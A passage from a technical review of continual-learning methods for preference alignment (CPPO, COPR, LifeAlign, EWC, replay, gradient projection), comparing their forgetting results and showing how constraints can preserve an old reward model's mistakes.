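| CPPO, weights set by a fixed rule | +0.164 | 2.98 |

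EWC and distillation roughly halved the loss without harming performance on the new posts, but CPPO did much better. Its advantage was less clear in a second experiment, which used Llama models with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues divided 18 Reddit forums into three groups, chosen so that reward models trained on one group did poorly on the others, and trained on each group in turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, average performance on earlier groups fell by 0.013 to 0.015 with CPPO, 0.017 with ordinary training and 0.0004 with retraining on all the data. Results varied by 0.02 to 0.035 between runs, so these differences could easily be noise.

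#### COPR

*COPR* trains the policy directly on ranked answers, without a reward model. For each prompt, it calculates how an ideal policy would divide its probability among the available answers, then trains the policy to match those shares. It stores the shares for a sample of old prompts and penalises the policy if it moves too far from them. The penalty gets stronger when the policy breaks the limit for an earlier task and weaker when the policy is well within it.

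In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, then on summarising Reddit posts, then on continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The competing replay methods kept 5% of the old data.

| Method | Average score after all three tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
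| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Training on example answers with EWC | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| RLHF repeated on all the data | 0.786 | Not reported |

COPR came close to full retraining. EWC forgot less but scored lower overall, so low forgetting alone doesn't make a method good. Removing COPR's constraints increased the loss on earlier tasks to 0.056. Replacing them with ordinary replay gave a loss of 0.025, and replacing them with a fixed penalty gave 0.028. Most of the benefit therefore came from using old examples at all, and a smaller part from how COPR used them.

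*COPR* attributes CPPO's weaker results here to its reward model, arguing that the weight penalty is a bottleneck when tasks differ greatly. This is plausible, since questions, summaries and film reviews have less in common than posts from different forums. But *COPR* doesn't report the reward model's accuracy after each task, which would test this explanation.

#### LifeAlign

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer sequence of six datasets, which cover following instructions, giving answers of human quality, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, learns each dataset with low-rank adapters, first from example answers and then from comparisons.

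LifeAlign mixes stored examples into each stage and changes the DPO loss so that comparisons the policy already ranks well count for less. If the policy's implied probability for the preferred answer is q, the loss is

−(1 − q)² × log q

The extra factor is 0.81 at q = 0.1 and 0.01 at q = 0.9, so training has little effect on well-learned comparisons, whether old or new.

After each task, the method keeps the main directions of the adapter's total change, enough to account for 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise. It then splits the result into a part that lies along earlier tasks' changes and a part at right angles to them, halves the first part, and leaves the second unchanged. If an earlier task moved the weights along (1, 0) and the new change is (−0.8, 0.6), the policy receives (−0.4, 0.6).

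Unlike gradient projection, this step halves the overlapping part of a new change whether or not the change would harm old behaviour. A change of (0.8, 0.6), which continues in the earlier direction, would also shrink to (0.4, 0.6). Halving the overlapping part still worked better than removing it completely or leaving it alone.

The next table gives scores out of 100 from a language model that judged the answers.

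| Method | Average change on earlier tasks | Score on the last task | Average score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned prompts | +3.3 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| EWC | −11.8 | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 68.9 | 46.1 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 64.9 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 73.4 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks together | Not applicable | 68.6 | 57.0 |

LifeAlign matched a policy trained on all six tasks together. EWC scored 55.1 on the last task, compared with 66.9 for a policy trained on the tasks in order without protection against forgetting, and it still forgot a lot. A single penalty strength may have been a poor choice for this sequence. The method with learned prompts lost nothing on earlier tasks but had the lowest score on the last one.

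Without its two additions, LifeAlign is much like ordinary replay, and it lost an average of 7.0 points on earlier tasks. Adding only the changed loss function reduced this drop to 4.5 points, while adding only the clean-up step nearly eliminated it. The results were less decisive with a Mistral model, where LifeAlign lost 1.7 points and replay lost 3.5. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

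A robot experiment suggests that limiting change may achieve little without old data. *HINT-WAM* (2026) trained a robot policy by distillation on movements the policy itself had sampled, which kept it closer to its existing behaviour than ordinary imitation did. When the policy was trained only on new tasks, its success rate on the original tasks still fell from 96.6% to 44.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 37.5%. With replay of old data, the success rate stayed within 1.5 points of the original policy's.

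### Preserving old mistakes

A constraint that preserves correct rankings can also preserve mistakes that new feedback was meant to fix. Suppose longer answers in round 1 were usually better for other reasons, so the reward model learned a weight of 1 on length, although people don't care about length itself. In round 2, people compare answers that differ only by one unit of length and choose the longer one half the time, so the correct weight is 0.

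If the old weight has an importance of 0.2 and the loss on the new pair is half the squared error in its gap, EWC leaves the following weight on length.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Final weight on length |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

The same penalty would have helped if the weight of 1 had been correct. Importance measures how strongly the old predictions depended on a weight, regardless of whether those predictions were right.

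Like replaying stored score gaps, distillation can preserve the old model's mistakes, but when the answers are unlabelled, developers can't identify the wrong rankings and exclude them. The problem is worse for preferences the old model never learned. In one experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, a model trained on harmlessness had 38% accuracy on helpfulness. Preserving its score gaps on helpfulness during the next stage would have protected more wrong rankings than right ones.

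The gradient used in gradient projection determines what the method preserves. The original method preserves the model's old outputs, including the wrong ones. The version in *HPSv3++* uses the gradient of the loss on labelled comparisons, so it doesn't preserve the model's mistakes where the old label was correct. It does preserve mistakes in the labels and preferences that people no longer hold.

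The old reward model's mistakes can also affect the new data. *HPSv3++* discarded a new label if both the old reward model and a separate language model disagreed with the annotator. This probably removed many careless labels, but it could also have removed correct ones in cases where both models were wrong. Those labels would have been especially useful for correcting the old reward model. Filtering out disagreements also makes the new data less likely to cause forgetting, which is another reason not to credit projection for the small loss on the old benchmark.

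Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their policies. When they gave every summary the same weight on retention, the gain of 0.164 on the old posts, which were about relationships, became a loss of 0.051, and the score on the new posts, which were about other topics, fell from 2.98 to 2.52. They explain that the policy was then retaining poor summaries as well as good ones.

Developers can reduce this drawback by asking current labellers to judge a sample of old pairs before choosing what to protect. They could then distil only on pairs where the old reward model agrees with the new judgements, and choose λ by measuring accuracy on those pairs and on the latest comparisons. This requires some old answers and new labels, which removes part of the advantage over replay.
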